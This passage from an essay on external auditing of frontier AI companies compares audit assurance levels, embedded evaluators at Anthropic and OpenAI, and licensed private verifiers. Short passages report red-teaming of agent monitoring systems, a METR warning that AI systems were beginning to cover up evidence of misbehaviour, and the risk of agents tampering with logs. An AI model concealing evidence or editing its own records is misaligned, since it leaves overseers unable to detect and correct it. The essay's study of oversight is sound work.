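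| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system in several versions, plus selected documents | Most of what the company says | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
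| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the tracking systems work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Tampering with the tracking systems; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Very little | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

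The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026 the researchers considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and expected it to become practical by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

By these definitions, METR's embedded work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. In some ways METR gets more access than AAL-2 requires, but Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, which an AAL-3 auditor would see. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor also interviews staff in many departments, which is difficult when OpenAI decides whom Apollo can speak to freely.

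The important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because up to AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is basically honest. Whether that assumption is fair depends partly on the company's internal organisation. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors need to know who produced a document and what incentives the writer had in order to judge how far to trust it. A test report is better evidence if its writer had nothing to gain from the launch. Below AAL-3, outside auditors therefore partly depend on the internal separation that they might be hired to replace.

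Even an AAL-4 auditor can only detect problems, because the framework gives auditors at the upper levels wide authority to examine a company's decisions but none to reverse them. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for them. However, they say clearly that the cheaper audits can prove little.

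### Outsourcing the work but not the responsibility

Regulators in other fields let companies buy in help with checking, but they don't let them hand over responsibility for the result.

- **Banks worldwide:** The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised in 2012 that a bank's board remains ultimately responsible for internal audit even if the bank outsources it.
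- **American banks:** In a 2003 policy statement, federal regulators took the same position. They also wanted contracts to bar the outside firm from making management decisions, and asked banks to plan for the firm's sudden departure.
- **Audit firms:** Under ISQM 1, a firm that uses people or software from a service provider has to make sure they are suitable, and remains responsible for its own quality management system.
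- **Clinical trials:** Under ICH E6(R3), the 2025 edition of the international guideline on good clinical practice, a drug company can transfer trial work to a contractor but keeps ultimate responsibility for it and must oversee the contractor. Any task that the contract doesn't transfer stays with the drug company.

The rule gives companies a reason to check their contractors. If a company could pass on the blame along with the work, the cheapest and most lenient contractor would be the most attractive. The people harmed by an AI system may have no contract with either its developer or the evaluator.

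The EU's Code of Practice comes close to this position. Gomez and colleagues explain that the board or an equivalent body remains responsible for overseeing severe risks, no matter how a company organises its assurance.

AI companies don't claim that outside monitoring can replace their internal safety work. The Frontier Model Forum writes that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that independent evaluations "supplement" those under its own framework, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as a source of "additional evidence". Anthropic says it wants to be "publicly accountable for the decisions we're making", which implies that it will keep making them. According to ITPro, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also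 put the responsibility on the company, saying that if it isn't confident that its product is safe, "then don't release it".

These statements also suit the companies, because keeping the responsibility lets them keep control. But they match the practice in banking and medicine, where regulators had no such motive. Many published frameworks don't mention internal audit, however, so it is unclear exactly what the outsiders complement.

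### The case for relying on outsiders

One argument for outside monitoring is that dividing tasks among employees doesn't change their incentives, because they still work for the same company. A tester with a separate manager may still own shares and fear the consequences of speaking up, as some of Boeing's in-house checkers did. The tester may also share the builders' blind spots. An outsider with no shares and a different employer avoids most of these problems.

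This is a good reason not to rely on internal checks alone, but a weaker reason to drop them, because outsiders depend on the developer for access and can also come to favour it. Outsiders may also think much like insiders. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of people with new PhDs in AI go straight into the private sector. Evaluators who hire from this small pool will get some of the companies' assumptions along with the expertise.

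The argument about incentives also applies much better to some duties than to others. Independence matters most when someone judges finished work. Someone deciding in the middle of the night whether to stop a run also needs independence, but must first be available to make the decision.

Small developers have a more practical argument. A company with 60 employees, only four of whom understand biological weapons, can't form five independent groups, while an evaluator that serves several developers can keep specialists busy all year. This argument is sound but limited. With outside investigators and auditors, the company would need three internal groups instead of five, and the group that approves models could be two people. It could also hire outsiders for its most difficult tests.

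But few frontier developers are short of money. At SB 53's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue, and a dozen more employees would not cost much more than several such audits. A company of that size can easily afford separate teams and outside help to supplement them.

### The case against relying on outsiders

Outside monitors learn most of what they know from insiders. All the non-public evidence that METR used in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report came from Anthropic. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR noted that it hadn't assessed whether the company was right to leave out some non-public evidence.

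According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed also argue that its embedded evaluations make it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the company's limits on who can talk to Apollo Research in confidence support their point. OpenAI did let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential. Readers can then discount the conclusions accordingly, but they still don't have the missing evidence.

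Outsiders can reduce their reliance on a developer's claims by testing its safeguards themselves. An evaluator who gets a harmful action past a monitoring system has direct evidence that the system is flawed. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's agent monitoring and security systems and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

For everything else, the value of outside checking depends on the quality of the inside checking. Auditors of company accounts plan their work with a rough formula:

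*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

The chance that a serious error survives the audit equals the chance that it arises, times the chance that the company's own controls miss it, times the chance that the auditor misses it. Suppose an error is certain to arise and the auditor will accept a 5% chance that it survives. If independent checkers inside the company miss 20% of such errors, the auditor can miss up to 25% of the ones they missed. If the company has no effective checkers, the auditor can miss at most 5% of all such errors.

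Without internal checks, a reviewer who wants to detect a faulty share of 5% in session records has to read 59 records instead of 28. An outsider can therefore make up for the missing checks with about twice as much work, provided that the records are accurate. If the engineers who break a rule can also edit the logs, no sample is large enough. Somebody inside the company has to prevent the people and AI agents whose work is logged from tampering with the logs. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their recording tools as critical security infrastructure.

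Outside reviews also tend to come late. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least 50 and 66 days after the report came out. It published its review of a section of the February report on 8 May, at least 69 days after that report. At the usual pace of major releases, each review came out about halfway to the next release or later. Anthropic may have heard the main points sooner, but it had already made the decisions defended in the reports.

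Embedding evaluators inside the developer is meant to fix this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the breach support the argument. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board. However, the leaders of OpenAI's incident response already worked there and apparently had not heard about it, so an embedded evaluator would still depend on someone passing the information on.

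Finally, an outsider can't order anyone to fix a deficiency. This is a weaker objection than it seems, because internal auditors can't either, and shouldn't be able to. Whoever makes the findings, a company needs someone with authority who has to respond to them. Publication puts pressure on that person, but a board committee that can halt a release can do more, and faster.

### Licensed private verifiers

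Some people would strengthen outside checking by having the government license the organisations that do it. The best-known proposals come from Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, and from Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Scholl describes Fathom's version in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers certified by one of these verifiers would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier whose clients failed to meet the standards could lose its licence.

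In 2023, Hadfield and Clark proposed a stricter system, in which governments would require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator that could impose its own penalties. Under Fathom's plan, a verifier's only serious sanction is to refuse a certificate, which costs the verifier income.

Supporters hope that competition will lead verifiers to invent better tests faster than a government agency could. That is attractive when nobody agrees on how to measure whether a model is safe. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, also argues that private verifiers could separate facts from political choices.

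Scholl finds this hope fanciful and points out that good evidence about vaccines hasn't kept them out of politics. His main objection is that verifiers would compete for clients on speed and price, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008, even though those agencies also had government approval. Customers wouldn't necessarily correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because they might be inside when it burns, but much of the harm from an AI model could fall on people who never bought it. Some customers might even prefer a lenient verifier because the product would then have more features.

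Letting developers choose their verifiers can do harm even if every verifier is honest. Suppose each verifier independently has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe model by mistake. If a developer can try five verifiers and needs only one certificate, its unsafe model has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing. If the government instead assigned two verifiers and required both to pass the model, the chance would be 1%. The two figures would be closer if the verifiers used similar methods, because they would often make the same mistake, but the rule about who chooses would still matter more than the skill of any one verifier.

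Assigning verifiers would end their competition for clients, as Scholl objects, but governments could still reward those that publish tests others adopt.

Scholl doesn't propose an alternative, but his argument points towards a public regulator that doesn't need clients. Such a regulator could order a company to stop, which METR can't do. It could also require a company to give evaluators continued access. However, a government review is not automatically independent. In May 2026 the White House was considering a review of new models that it would design with industry executives and that might not be able to block a release. Hatheway objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. She would prefer a network of research institutes at universities and non-profits, with stable funding and their own computing power.

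A regulator wouldn't remove the need for internal separation either. The largest American banks have government examiners in their offices, outside auditors for their accounts, and internal audit departments. The examiners can punish a bank for a bad decision, but they don't approve its daily trades. A public regulator for AI would have authority that private evaluators lack, but it would be no better placed than they are to answer an alert within 30 minutes.

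### When would outside monitoring come closest?

Outside monitoring could be an adequate substitute for an internal audit department and an internal investigation team under fairly demanding conditions:

- Someone other than the developer chooses and pays the evaluators, on terms of several years that the developer can't cut short. Brundage and colleagues already require independent payment at AAL-3.
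- The evaluators receive the logs directly, in a copy that neither the developer's staff nor its agents can change.
- They can speak to any employee in confidence, and can publish unfavourable conclusions along with a list of what they were refused.
- One organisation investigates and another audits, and neither builds safeguards or runs the tests that the developer relies on for launches.
- A named executive has to answer each serious finding by a fixed date, and an unanswered finding goes to a board committee that can halt the work.
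- A third party checks the evaluators, for example by planting flaws or repeating some of their tests without warning.

Several evaluators would help with most of these problems and reduce the damage if one became too friendly with the developer. The Straits Times reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations.

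No current agreement meets all of the conditions. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest, because donors pay for it, Anthropic can't veto its conclusions, and METR doesn't do Anthropic's testing for it. But Anthropic chose METR, and nothing published requires the company to keep METR on or respond to its findings by a set date. Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments, and identify blind spots", as quoted by ITPro, and to track the decisions that govern how it builds and releases models. Tracking decisions is an auditor's job, and evaluators can do it well only if the people who made a decision did not also write the record of it.
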